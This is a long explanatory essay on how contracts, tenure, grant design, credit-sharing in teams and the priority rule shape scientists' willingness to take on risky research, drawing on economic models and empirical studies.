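In Gross and Bergstrom's model, the community chooses rewards for its own members. A company that employs researchers aims instead to get hard work on risky projects for as little pay as possible. *Initiative* (Chade and Swinkels, 2025) studies this problem. A worker can choose a safe project, which takes no effort and tends to give middling results, or a risky one, in which effort matters. A poor result is evidence of low effort but also of initiative, meaning the willingness to take on the risky project.

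In their simplest example, the safe project always gives a middling result. Moderate effort on the risky project gives a low, middling or high result with equal probability, and reduces the worker's satisfaction by 1 unit. The worker could get 1 unit from a job elsewhere. The table gives the cheapest rewards, in units of satisfaction, that will produce moderate effort on the risky project.

| | Employer sees which project the worker chose | Employer does not see it |
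|---|---|---|
| Low result | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Middling result | 2.63 | 1.00 |
| High result | 2.95 | 4.38 |
| Average cost to the employer | 2.63 | 3.42 |

Under the rewards in the left-hand column, the risky project gives the worker 2 units on average, or 1 after subtracting effort. If the employer could not see the choice, the worker would take the safe project and collect 2.63 for no effort. The rewards in the right-hand column remove this temptation. They give slightly more for failure, but the biggest cut by far is to the reward for a middling result. Chade and Swinkels conclude that the usual advice to tolerate failure is incomplete, because employers must also avoid rewarding mediocre results too generously.

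The planner in Gross and Bergstrom's example does something similar. The planner's scheme is harsher on failure than the community's, yet it produces bolder science because a trivial paper is rewarded hardly more than no paper. In Kellogg Insight's *Is Your Team Playing It Too Safe?* (2024), Swinkels describes universities in these terms, saying that mediocre work in a given year is worth little more to them than nothing, while important work is worth far more than either.

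However, Chade and Swinkels construct cases in which the employer should punish the very worst results more severely than before. This can happen when hard work on a risky project often ends in a middling result. Cutting the reward for middling results then weakens the incentive to work, and the employer has to restore it by punishing the worst results. They suggest that universities do this when they make summer pay depend on presenting a plausible research plan, a test that only someone who had done almost nothing would fail. The new rewards also raise the employer's cost, by 30% in the example, and some employers would do better to settle for safe work.

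Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, extends the problem to two periods. In each, a worker can use the usual method, try a new one or do nothing. Suppose the usual method works 80% of the time. The new one has a 75% chance of working at first, but if it does, it has a 96% chance of working again. A worker who tries it and returns to the usual method after a failure can expect 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.67 successes, compared with 1.6 from using the usual method twice. The new method is therefore worth trying, even though it is more likely to fail at first.

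An employer who paid for success in the first period would steer the worker back to the usual method. The cheapest contract in Manso's model therefore pays nothing for an early success by itself and rewards success in the second period. It may also pay for an early failure, because that can be better evidence than two successes that the worker tried something new. With the numbers above, a first-period failure is 1.25 times as likely under the new method as under the usual one, while two successes in a row are only 1.125 times as likely. The employer should then pay for the failure if the new method is burdensome enough for the worker, and add a reward for two successes so that the worker doesn't fail on purpose by doing nothing. Under such a contract, a worker who fails twice can earn more than one who succeeds and then fails.

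Such a contract has to cover both periods from the start. With a separate contract for each period, the employer would pay more to get the new method tried, and sometimes could not get it tried at all.

The worker in Manso's model is indifferent to risk, like the worker in the algebra above, but still needs this protection. The difference is that the worker in the algebra received the full value of the results, while Manso's employer keeps the profit, pays as little as possible and cannot make the worker return money after a failure. So having no livelihood to lose is not enough to make a researcher bold. If developers rewarded an AI model mainly for early success, it could learn to stay with the usual method.

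## Tenure, grants and the tolerance of early failure

Under the contract in Manso's model, the employer commits from the start to tolerate early failure and reward later success. Tenure, which protects a professor's job, and long grants, which protect the laboratory, partly resemble this contract. Both should encourage exploration, because a new line of work often fails at first and is only worth starting if the job and the laboratory will still exist when it begins to succeed.

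Suppose a new technique has an even chance of working in any three-year period. If a funder reviews laboratories after three years and closes those without results, half of the scientists who try the technique will lose their laboratories. If the funder waits six years, only a quarter will. The longer wait halves the risk of trying the same technique.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes a scientist who gambled without that protection. In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to support three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on Capecchi's earlier work but advised dropping the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. They thought the introduced DNA would almost never reach its matching place in the genome. Capecchi accepted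 the grant and put nearly all of the effort into the third project, knowing that the money would stop if it produced nothing in time. It worked within four years. The reviewers of the 1984 renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. It is harder to find examples of scientists who followed such advice and dropped their projects.

### Economists after tenure

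US universities usually hire a new professor for a fixed trial period, then either grant tenure, which normally lasts for life, or end the appointment. The deadline gives junior professors a reason to choose projects they can finish in time. Tenure removes that reason, but it also removes a reason to work hard, which brings back the conflict between encouraging risk and encouraging effort.

In *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep followed 980 professors from leading US economics and finance departments, from five years before tenure to ten years after. They divided credit for each paper equally among its authors and counted "homeruns", the most cited 10% of papers published in a year, and "bombs", the least cited 10%. A researcher who starts taking more risks should produce more of both.

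Output peaked around the year of tenure. Over the next two years, papers and homeruns each fell by about 30%. Some of this fall is expected, because universities grant tenure to people who have just had a run of success. The later decline is harder to explain this way. Between the second and the tenth year after tenure, papers fell by another 15% and homeruns by another 35%, while bombs rose by 35%. Brogaard and colleagues conclude that economists take fewer risks once they have tenure.

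Committee work could explain why economists published fewer papers after tenure, but a busy researcher would presumably drop the weakest projects first, and weak papers became more common. Age alone doesn't explain the decline either, since people who received tenure after five, six or seven years all peaked around their own tenure date. The decline was just as large among professors who had started at ten elite universities, and among papers with at least ten years to attract citations. The tenured economists also showed no clear tendency to enter new fields, publish in new journals or work with new co-authors.

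The evidence for a decline in quality is stronger than the evidence for a decline in risk-taking. Brogaard and colleagues acknowledge that trying something innovative and failing "looks a lot like shirking". If tenured economists were taking more risks and leaving their failures unpublished, they would publish fewer papers, but a larger share of those papers should be homeruns. That share fell from 20% in the tenure year to 15% ten years later. If they were turning their failures into minor papers, bombs would become more common, as they did, but homeruns should also have increased unless risky projects produced them less often than ordinary work did. A few of these economists may have been pursuing discoveries so rare that they would barely show up in a sample of 980 people. For the group as a whole, lower effort is a simpler explanation, and it would produce weaker papers without any change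 in the appetite for risk.

### What changes in other disciplines

Economists' publishing after tenure is not typical of scientists in general. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 professors in 15 disciplines who received tenure at US universities between 2012 and 2015, from five years before tenure to five years after. Output rose steeply before tenure in every discipline and, on average, peaked the year before tenure. It then fell in economics, business, mathematics, sociology and political science. In the other ten disciplines, which rely more on laboratories, grants and larger teams, it stayed close to its peak. Very few professors stopped publishing, and in the laboratory disciplines most published more per year after tenure than before.

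The professors also changed what they worked on. Tripodi and colleagues grouped each professor's papers into topics by shared references. About two-thirds of the professors started at least one new topic within five years of tenure, about a third dropped one, and almost all continued at least one. Work on the old topics declined in all 15 disciplines, so the laboratory disciplines kept up their output by adding new topics.

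A topic can be new to a professor without being new to science. To measure whether work was new to science, Tripodi and colleagues looked at which journals each paper cited together. They gave every pair of cited journals a *z*-score, which compares how often papers cite the two together with how often they would if the citations were shuffled at random. A negative score means that the pairing is rarer than chance. They counted a paper as novel if the tenth percentile of its scores was below zero, which means that at least about a tenth of its pairs were rarer than chance. For a paper that cites 21 journals, that is about 21 of its 210 pairs.

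After tenure, papers by the same professor in the same subfield were 1.6 percentage points more likely to be novel. Among papers in the same journal, the difference was 0.7 points. Both differences are small, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the analysis covered more than 400,000 papers. The estimates do not adjust for calendar year, so they could include a general drift towards unusual references. A second measure, which ranks each paper against others from the same subfield and year, also rose, so drift is probably not the whole explanation.

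Meanwhile, the professors produced fewer hits, meaning papers among the most cited 5% in their subfield and year, and hits made up a smaller share of their papers. More novelty and fewer hits is roughly what we would expect if job security had freed people to take risks. In Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025), Tripodi links the new work to that freedom, though the article notes that the study found general patterns rather than causes.

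Two details fit this explanation less well. First, output changed abruptly around tenure, but novelty rose gradually. The delay between starting a project and publishing papers could make a sudden change of plan look gradual, but many other mid-career changes could also explain the gradual rise. Second, the missing hits seem to come from old topics rather than new ones. Among the roughly 5,000 professors who started a new topic, papers on that topic were more likely to be hits than papers that continued an old one. The old topics had produced the most hits before tenure, then produced fewer. That looks more like old lines of research being exhausted than risky new projects failing, although the comparison leaves out anyone whose new topic never produced a paper.

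Some hits may not have been recognized yet. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers report that highly novel papers are less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited 1% in the first three years after publication, but nearly twice as likely after fifteen years. The professors' papers in the study were published no later than 2020, and some had had little time to gain recognition.

Lower effort probably explains part of the decline in the five disciplines where output fell. It is a less convincing explanation for laboratory disciplines, although students and junior researchers do much of the work there and could maintain the output of a professor who had slowed down. Selection must also play a part in every discipline, because the study includes only people who won tenure. Many of them won it because of an unusually good run of papers, which few would have kept up anyway.

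To test whether the pattern was specific to tenure, Tripodi and colleagues looked at people with similar doctorates who had not received tenure, had moved to Britain, Germany or France, or worked for US government bodies such as national laboratories. They also compared tenure-track professors with other staff at two large universities. None of these groups showed the same abrupt change in output. The comparisons cover the number of papers and, for some groups, the timing of the most cited one, but not novelty, which might have risen without tenure too. The evidence that job security leads to bolder work is therefore a small, gradual change with no comparison group.

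### When competition favours bold laboratories

A field's appetite for risk depends on which laboratories survive as well as on what scientists choose. O'Connor uses a computer simulation to argue that cautious research can spread through students. The simulation also produces a surprising result about competition.

The model starts with 100 laboratories, each equally likely to be cautious or bold. In every round, a cautious laboratory has an 80% chance of success, which earns it 1 unit of credit. Bold laboratories succeed less often but earn more when they do, and some are much better at bold research than others. After each round, the oldest laboratory in a random sample closes. In another random sample, the laboratory with the most accumulated credit sends a student to found a new one in the same style.

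In one of O'Connor's settings, a bold success is worth 5 units and the success rates of bold laboratories range from 0 to 18%. By O'Connor's formula, about a third of these laboratories never succeed, and the average one earns about 0.25 units per round, compared with 0.8 for a cautious laboratory. But the best earn up to 0.9. Since only the most successful laboratories produce founders, the bold style can spread even though it earns less on average. Larger samples make the competition fiercer, and in O'Connor's simulations they made boldness more likely to win. The philosopher Kyle Stanford had suggested the opposite, that severe competition for jobs discourages risk-taking.

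The result depends on students being able to repeat their supervisor's success, which is harder with bold work. When O'Connor gave new bold laboratories a fresh, random success rate, the bold style lost its advantage and cautious laboratories tended to take over.

The result also depends on how laboratories close. In the simulation they close because of age, never because of failure, so every laboratory in effect has tenure, and a bold one can survive years of failure before a large success. O'Connor notes that in practice young researchers have to publish within a short time to get a job, which might favour dependable projects. Competition may therefore reward boldness in laboratories that can survive a bad decade but punish it in people who have three years to prove themselves. The simulation shows that this is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens.

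### Grants that forgive a slow start

Manso and two colleagues tested the idea of tolerating early failure by comparing two ways of paying for biomedical research. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years, supported a specific project with results planned in advance, and was hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, supported "people, not projects" and let researchers change direction when an idea didn't work. Its appointments usually lasted five years and were typically renewed at least once. At renewal, researchers submitted only their five best papers, although they had published 29 on average. Anyone who lost the appointment received two more years of funding, which gave them time to find other support without closing their laboratory.

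Azoulay and colleagues checked whether the institute was lenient at first. The institute ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remaining ones at the second. A better publication record clearly improved a researcher's chances at the second review but not at the first. This pattern is close to the contract in Manso's model.

The study covered 73 Howard Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995. Azoulay and colleagues compared them with 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and still relied mainly on outside grants. They chose prizewinners over ordinary NIH grantees because the institute picks people who are already exceptional. They gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the investigators in features such as earlier hits, NIH funding and career stage, and left out people with no good match. They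 then compared how much each group's output changed from before the appointments to after.

The investigators' paper output rose by 39% relative to the prizewinners', with increases of 55% for papers among the most cited 5% of their year and 97% for the most cited 1%. The investigators also used newer keywords, repeated about 10% fewer of their old ones and attracted citations from a wider range of journals. The two groups published at similar rates for three years after the appointments and began to diverge only after four or five. A funder that judged the programme after three years would have seen no benefit, and an AI research agent with a small computing budget might likewise use it up before a new approach showed any benefit.

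Azoulay and colleagues also counted "flops", papers that did worse in citations than anything the scientist had published before the appointment, and found 35% more among the investigators. They regard this as evidence of riskier choices, since merely picking rising stars should not have led to more flops. But total output had risen by about as much, so the proportion of flops may not have changed. The two figures come from different statistical methods, so they can't be compared exactly. The changes in topic are better evidence of exploration, because publishing more papers would not by itself make their keywords newer.

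It is also hard to say which part of the programme mattered. Howard Hughes investigators had generous budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. They received detailed advice from eminent reviewers and may have attracted bolder students. The institute did not choose them at random, and its committees may be good at spotting people who are about to try something new. Azoulay and colleagues point out that universities nominate the candidates, so adventurous professors could not apply on their own, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The study provides good evidence that the programme as a whole helped a group of outstanding scientists, but weaker evidence that tolerance of early failure was the reason.

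Professors produced fewer hits after tenure, while Howard Hughes investigators produced many more. Both groups had some protection from early failure, but the investigators faced a demanding review later. Money and selection could account for much of the difference. Manso's model would also predict it, since security without a later reward gives a researcher freedom to explore but no particular reason to make the exploration succeed.

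### Reviewers, applicants and payrolls

Most scientists depend on ordinary grants, which could make them cautious in three ways. Reviewers may reject risky proposals, applicants may stop writing them, and the heads of large laboratories may avoid risk because they have staff to pay. The evidence is much stronger for some of these pressures than for others.

The largest body of evidence is about reviewers. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers describe an experiment at Harvard Medical School in which Boudreau and colleagues measured the novelty of research proposals by their use of new keywords. Reviewers gave lower scores to more novel proposals, and penalized the most novel ones most. Boudreau and colleagues think experts undervalue such proposals because they misjudge ideas beyond what they know, not because they knowingly avoid risk. Of these studies, this one comes closest to causal evidence,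 although very novel proposals may have had other weaknesses.

Similar patterns appear outside experiments. The European Research Council, which exists to fund "high risk" work with high potential gains, was less likely to give its early-career grants to applicants who had published highly novel papers. They lost out mainly in the first round, when panels read only a short summary and a CV. Novel papers gain citations slowly, so a quick look at citation counts would put these applicants at a disadvantage even if nobody on the panel disliked risk.

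Panels may also penalise proposals that reviewers disagree about. If three reviewers give a safe proposal 7, 7 and 7 out of 10, and a bold one 10, 9 and 2, the averages are equal, but a panel that looks for consensus will probably choose the safe proposal. The bold one might still be the better investment if the two enthusiasts have understood something the third reviewer has missed.

Programme officers can be cautious too, not just peer reviewers. Between 1990 and 2006, those at the US National Science Foundation could fund high-risk projects without consulting outside reviewers, but they routinely spent only a small part of the money available. Franzoni and Stephan mention one exception to this pattern of caution. Backers on Experiment.com, where members of the public pledge money for research, neither favoured nor avoided projects whose descriptions suggested more uncertainty.

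The biochemist Katalin Karikó's career shows how failing to win grants can lead to losing a job. Karikó spent the early 1990s at the University of Pennsylvania trying to turn messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, into medicines. Reviewers repeatedly rejected her grant applications, and the university eventually removed her from the faculty position that those grants would have supported. She stayed on in a lower post and later worked with the immunologist Drew Weissman, who paid for some of their early work from an NIH grant on another subject. In 2005 they published a way to stop the immune system from reacting to messenger RNA, which became important for the covid-19 vaccines. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers note that the reviewers may have been too timid, but that the immune reaction was a real and unsolved problem until that discovery.

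We know about this case, like Capecchi's, because the idea worked, and that limits what it can show. Reviewers who reject a hundred long shots will usually be right about most of them. Whether they are too cautious depends on how valuable the few successes would have been, which is hard to know when the research was never funded.

Evidence about applicants is more indirect. One NIH institute found that its spending on the most basic kind of research had fallen, and that the amount scientists requested for it had also fallen, by 21%. Its director suspected that scientists thought the institute wanted only work on diseases. Basic research is not the same as risky research, but scientists could respond in the same way to a funder's reputation for caution. At the European Research Council, young applicants rejected in the second round were less likely to produce novel papers afterwards than those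 who won. The rejected applicants may have learned to play safe, but they also had less money, and the winners may have had better ideas from the start.

The rewards for a successful gamble may be too small to make up for either problem. Franzoni and Stephan cite a study by Foster and colleagues of biomedical papers about chemicals, in which papers on previously unexplored relationships gained 52% more citations on average than papers that repeated known ones. A scientist who cared only about citations would gain from the unexplored topic only if its chance of producing a paper was more than 66% (1/1.52) of the chance for the familiar one. A familiar project that works nine times in ten would therefore beat an unexplored one that works five times in ten. A scientist who also worried about having no publications would want even better odds.

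Proposals can also make scientists look more cautious than they are. Established researchers often use an existing grant to start the next project, then apply for funding once they know the project works. The panel sees a safe proposal, although the scientist has already taken the risk. Azoulay and colleagues note that many NIH applicants propose work that is already well advanced. Newcomers mostly cannot do this because they have no earlier grant to draw on, which may help to explain why people at the start of their careers feel the pressure most.

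The idea that large laboratories play safe so they can keep paying their staff has the least direct support. It is plausible, since a laboratory head who risks a grant also risks the jobs it pays for. O'Connor cites the philosopher Adrian Currie's suggestion that laboratory heads may avoid risk to protect their students and junior researchers, and that cautious students may avoid risky laboratories. Researchers in grant-funded posts also risk their own salaries. In 2021, Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers knew of no research that directly tested why funders avoid risky work, and they offered their explanations, including the effect of grant-funded posts, as hypotheses.

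### Large teams and secure money

If grants make scientists cautious, small teams with grants should behave more like large ones. Wu and colleagues found signs of this in 477,702 papers from 2004 to 2014 that acknowledged support from major public funders in the United States, Europe, China, Germany and Japan. Funded small teams were no more disruptive than large teams. The funded papers had an average disruption score of −0.0024, at about the 31st percentile of all papers from the period. The average for Nobel Prize papers was in the top 2%.

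Wu and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Reviewers may choose conservative projects, applicants may design proposals to please conservative reviewers, or small teams may find it hard to change direction once they have to deliver what they promised. The Howard Hughes programme removed this last constraint by funding people rather than projects, which may be one reason its investigators moved into new topics.

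These explanations remain untested, and the result has the usual weaknesses of the disruption index. Funders may prefer scientists who already do developmental work. Longer reference lists might also have pulled the scores of funded papers towards zero. The finding does suggest that size doesn't explain all the caution of large teams, since large projects usually need grants and grants may also make scientists more cautious.

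Tenure secures a professor's job, but the technicians, students and junior researchers on a large team still depend on the next grant. This may be one reason output holds up after tenure in laboratory disciplines but falls in mathematics and economics, where professors can continue with little outside money, though Tripodi and colleagues did not test this explanation. They did find that professors in laboratory disciplines also shifted towards more novel work, so needing to fund a laboratory evidently doesn't rule out exploration.

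The Howard Hughes study is more encouraging, because its investigators explored more once their funding was secure. They typically led groups of 10 to 25 people, large enough to have a serious payroll, which suggests that a group of that size can be bold if an early failure will not close it. However, the study did not compare large groups with small ones, so it can't show whether size makes people more cautious when funding is equally secure.

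Size could even help a laboratory tolerate failure. If it has eight separate projects, one or two can fail and it will still have results to show at renewal, unlike a scientist with a single project. A large team loses this advantage when everybody works on the same thing, such as one particle detector, because many jobs then depend on that one project.

Studies of team size mostly count a paper's authors, which is a poor guide to how many jobs depend on the paper. Ten tenured professors from ten universities may write a paper together without putting anyone's salary at risk. A paper with two authors may come from a laboratory of thirty people that must soon renew its main grant, and the fear of having nothing to show would be much stronger there.

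## Shared credit in teams

Everyone in a laboratory can lose their jobs if it loses a grant, but when a project succeeds, its authors share the credit. Sharing reduces each member's credit for a safe result as well as for a breakthrough, so the usual argument that it makes teams cautious is incomplete. Whether sharing favours the safe result depends on how other people assign the credit and on what happens to each member after a failure.

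### How committees assign credit

Suppose a doctoral student, two colleagues and a famous laboratory head write a paper worth 12 units of credit. A hiring committee that only counts the papers on a CV gives each of them full credit, for a total of 48 units. If the committee instead divides the credit equally, as Brogaard and colleagues did in their study of tenure, each author gets 3 units.

The committee could also go by the order of the names. According to Inside Higher Ed, sociologists list the lead author first, so a committee might give that person 6 units and the others 2 each. Economists list their names alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what. Andalón, de Fontenay and colleagues (2024), in *The Rise of Teamwork and Career Prospects in Academic Science*, point out that even an informative order may show who spent the most time on a paper but not who had the key insight.

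When the paper gives few clues, the committee has to guess from what it already believes about the authors. It might give the famous head 9 units of credit and everyone else 1. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for this tendency to credit the best-known scientist.

### Why division alone changes nothing

Suppose a scientist's utility is the square root of the credit they receive. A safe project is sure to bring 4 units of credit, for a utility of 2. A risky project has a 10% chance of bringing 100 units and otherwise brings nothing, for an average utility of 0.1 × √100 = 1. Working alone, the scientist chooses the safe project, even though the risky one brings more credit on average.

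If ten people carry out one of these projects and share the credit equally, the safe project gives each of them 0.4 units, for a utility of 0.63. The long shot gives each a 10% chance of 10 units, for an average utility of 0.32. Both utilities are about a third of what they were for a scientist working alone, so the safe project is still twice as attractive as the long shot, and sharing credit makes the scientists no more cautious than they would be alone.

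Sharing credit can even make scientists more willing to take risks. Suppose each scientist already has 4 units of credit from earlier work. For a scientist working alone, the safe project scores slightly higher than the long shot, 2.83 to 2.82. In a team of ten, the long shot scores higher, 2.17 to 2.10. Each person's stake in the project is then small compared with the credit they already have, so failure matters less and the long shot's higher average payoff matters more.

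The larger benefit comes from sharing several projects. If ten people each try a different long shot and pool the credit, each receives 10 units for every success. The chance of getting nothing falls from 90% to 35%, and average utility rises to about 2.49. Pooling ten safe projects still gives each person 4 units and a utility of 2, so the long shots are now the better choice. However, if all ten long shots depend on the same idea, average utility falls back to 1.

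In principle, a large team could therefore be a good place to take risks. The same reasoning would apply to AI instances trained on one shared reward, if they weighed rewards in this way. Sharing causes caution only if something else changes with it.

### What could make sharing cause caution

Suppose the long shot's chance of success is 30% instead of 10%, so a lone scientist would choose it. This makes the effect of each possible addition easier to see. The table gives one person's average utility in several situations.

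| | Safe project | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Team of ten, equal shares | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Working alone, failure costs 1 unit of utility | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| Team of ten, equal shares, failure costs each member 1 unit of utility | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Junior member of a team who gets 10% of the credit for a safe result but 2% for a breakthrough | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Full credit for ten joint safe papers, or for one long shot alone | 6.32 | 3.00 |

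The effect of blame is simplest when it is not divided. If a failed project ends the contracts of a ten-person team, each member loses a whole job. Each would have taken that risk for 10 units of credit, when a lone scientist would have stood to gain 100. This is the best version of the argument that sharing credit makes people timid, and it depends on the risk to their livelihoods as much as on credit. Large teams could also spread the blame so thinly that nobody suffers much. None of the research on credit discussed below measures how people divide blame for a failure.

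### When nobody knows who did the work

Uncertainty about who deserves credit doesn't necessarily favour safe work either. If a committee gave all the credit to one of the ten authors at random, the average utility of both projects would fall by the same proportion. Uncertainty encourages caution only if it reduces the credit a scientist expects for a bold success by a larger proportion than for a safe one. For example, a committee might believe that a student carried out a routine measurement but assume that a surprising idea came from the head of the laboratory. In the table's example, the student would prefer the safe project if their share of the credit for a breakthrough fell below about 4.4%.

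There is some evidence that young scientists suffer when others can't identify their contribution. Andalón and colleagues used a national survey to follow people who earned US doctorates in 217 fields between 1969 and 2004. They matched each person with the average number of authors per paper in their field around the time they graduated. The average across fields rose from 1.8 in 1970 to 3.6 in 2004. Among people who started out in academia, each additional author in the field average was associated with a 25% lower chance of getting a tenure-track post, a 28% lower chance of tenure and an 11% lower chance of federal research funding.

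They deliberately used the field's average team size rather than the size of each scientist's own teams. More co-authors can help one scientist get ahead of others, but if everyone gains co-authors, nobody gets ahead. They compare this to an exam graded on a curve, where a student who studies more gets a better grade but a whole class that studies more does not.

Andalón and colleagues think careers suffer because it is harder to judge any one author's contribution to a paper with many authors, so universities and funders turn to scientists who are already established. Their estimates would more than account for the average decline in tenure prospects over the period. But they did not measure how much employers knew about individual contributions. Another possible explanation is that fields with large teams produce more applicants for each post, since a laboratory head with ten students trains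 ten candidates for perhaps one future vacancy. The analysis adjusts for graduation year and for seven broad disciplines, but the number of applicants per post may also differ between narrower fields within a discipline.

It is also unclear whether young scientists in such a field would take more risks or fewer. Some might stick to work that is sure to produce a paper, while others might try riskier projects because they expect to lose out anyway. Andalón and colleagues suggest that young scientists may want to join smaller teams or diversify their projects so that their own contributions stand out, but this advice is about colleagues and workload more than risk.

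Committees also seem to rely on stereotypes when they lack information. In *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work*, Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues (2020) studied 613 economists who came up for tenure at leading US departments between 1985 and 2014. An additional co-authored paper was associated with a 7.4% increase in the probability of tenure for men but only 4.7% for women. The gap was much smaller for women who wrote with other women. Men and women who wrote mostly alone had similar tenure rates once the researchers allowed for paper quality.

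CVs cannot rule out that women contributed less to these joint papers, so Sarsons and colleagues ran an experiment in which people took quizzes and other participants predicted how they would do in later ones. Some predictors saw each person's own score, while others saw only the combined score of two people. When predictors saw only the combined score of a man and a woman on a subject stereotyped as male, they expected the woman to do worse in future. On subjects stereotyped as female, they gave both equal credit, although women tended to do better. They corrected that second judgement when they learned the real distribution of scores. In a further experiment with human resources staff, differences in credit also came largely from beliefs about how well men and women perform.

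The same pattern did not appear among sociologists in an earlier version of the research. Inside Higher Ed notes that listing the lead author first could explain this, although the sample was small. If so, clearer information about who did what reduces the bias. But this research concerns the reward for collaborating, not for taking risks. A woman who gets too little credit for joint papers has a reason to work alone, but her solo project could be either safe or risky. The bias would give her a reason to avoid risk only if committees discounted her part in breakthroughs more heavily than her part in ordinary papers, which the study did not test.

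### Full credit for every paper

Male economists in the same study received nearly full credit. Those who co-authored were no less likely to get tenure than comparable men who wrote alone, even though committees presumably knew less about what they had contributed.

Full credit gives scientists a reason to put their names on many papers. Ten scientists who each have time for one project could each do a tenth of the work on ten safe papers. With equal shares they would gain nothing, since each would still receive 4 units. With full credit each receives 40, for a utility of 6.32, far more than anyone can expect from pursuing a long shot alone. But they would do even better by dividing the work on ten long shots in the same way. Full credit therefore encourages caution only when bold work is harder to divide than safe work, which may often be the case. Ten people can each analyse a tenth of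 the samples in a survey of soil bacteria, but an odd hypothesis may need one person's full attention for a year.

In *Exploring Trade-offs in the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bikard, Murray and Gans (2015) followed the yearly research of 661 scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology over three decades to examine how credit affects the decision to collaborate. In their account, researchers weigh the productivity they gain by working together against how others will allocate the credit. NBER's *Scientific Teamwork*, which summarises this line of research, argues that a scientific community may have to ration credit among co-authors, because if every contributor were rewarded generously, scientists would form teams even for projects they could do better separately.

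This makes it plausible that credit rules affect how people organise their work. To conclude that they also make people cautious, we would need evidence that the additional joint projects are safer than the work they replace. Bikard and colleagues studied whether scientists collaborated, not how likely their projects were to fail. Neither their study nor those by Andalón and colleagues and by Sarsons and colleagues link the way a team shares credit to the research risk of the projects it chooses, so the claim that shared credit makes teams cautious remains untested.

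### When every member must agree

A team can also become cautious because of how it makes decisions, even if its members don't care about credit. Suppose a project needs the consent of all ten members, who decide independently. If each would agree to a bold project 90% of the time, it goes ahead only 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). If each would agree to a safe project 99% of the time, it goes ahead 90% of the time. A 9-point difference in each member's chance of agreeing becomes a difference of about 55 points for the team.

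Team size alone doesn't stop bold projects. If the same team needed only six votes out of ten, the bold project would go ahead 99.8% of the time. One person could also decide alone, as the head of a laboratory often does. Andalón and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Xu, Wu and Evans, which found that flat teams innovate while hierarchical ones develop existing ideas. If vetoes were the main problem, we might expect the opposite, since members of a flat team probably have more say. But a flat team doesn't have to require unanimity, and its members may be free to try things without asking anyone.

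Objections from colleagues can improve a team's work if they stop bad ideas more often than good ones. Singh and Fleming (2010), in *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs*, found that teams produced fewer very poor inventions than lone inventors and more extremely successful ones. If collaboration only made inventors more cautious, teams should have produced fewer of both. Singh and Fleming attribute the drop in poor inventions to more rigorous selection of ideas, and the rise in successful ones to the greater number of ways a group can combine what its members know.

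This is evidence against the idea that teams produce fewer of both the best and the worst results, but it is weaker evidence about which projects they choose at the start. Patent records, like citation data, mostly leave out abandoned projects. A very successful invention can also build closely on earlier ones, as many highly cited papers by large teams do. *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions* adds that whether teams outperform lone inventors depends on how easily an invention can be broken into parts. A team may have little advantage on a problem that one person has to grasp as a whole, and ambitious scientific ideas may often involve such problems.

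### The race to be first

Scientists also compete for credit with people outside their team. Under the priority rule, the first to make a discovery gets the credit, and those close behind get little or none. Some philosophers argue that this helps a field to try unlikely approaches. In 1990 Philip Kitcher argued that a field can benefit when its scientists want glory as well as truth, because some of them will then leave the most promising approach to others. He even allowed that vices such as greed could be useful, according to *research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that the rule is especially good at distributing effort among research programmes in a way that benefits society.

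Suppose twenty scientists want to be the first to solve the same problem. Approach A has a 50% chance of working and approach B has a 20% chance, however many people try it. If all twenty choose A, each has a 2.5% chance of being first. The first to switch to B would have a 15% chance, assuming that each approach is equally likely to get there first if both work. Scientists should keep switching until fifteen are working on A and five on B, when each has a 3% chance. The field's chance of solving the problem rises from 50% to 60%, even if each scientist cares only about being first. Risk aversion doesn't affect this choice, because the prize is the same for both approaches and only the chance of winning it differs.

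This result changes if everyone working on the winning approach receives an equal share of the prize. With utility again the square root of credit, the scientists settle with eighteen on A and only two on B. Joining a larger group means a smaller share, but people who dislike risk mind that less than a smaller chance of winning the whole prize. Dividing credit made no difference earlier because ten people worked on the project in either case. Sharing can draw people towards the likelier approach when they can choose how many others to share with.

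Real scientists would struggle to make such fine calculations, since they rarely know the odds or how many rivals have chosen each approach. As *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes, Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg slightly weakened two key assumptions of Kitcher's and Strevens's models and got qualitatively different behaviour. They conclude that the models are too fragile to show that the priority rule produces the best division of labour. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, separately objects that the rule discourages scientists from repeating each other's experiments. A field that spreads its effort well may therefore still be building on results that nobody has checked.

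The race can also lower the quality of the original work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A public database records when teams worked on each structure and how well the finished model fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential from what scientists knew about it beforehand, such as its type and how many papers already dealt with it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished their structures more than two months faster, and the resulting models were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

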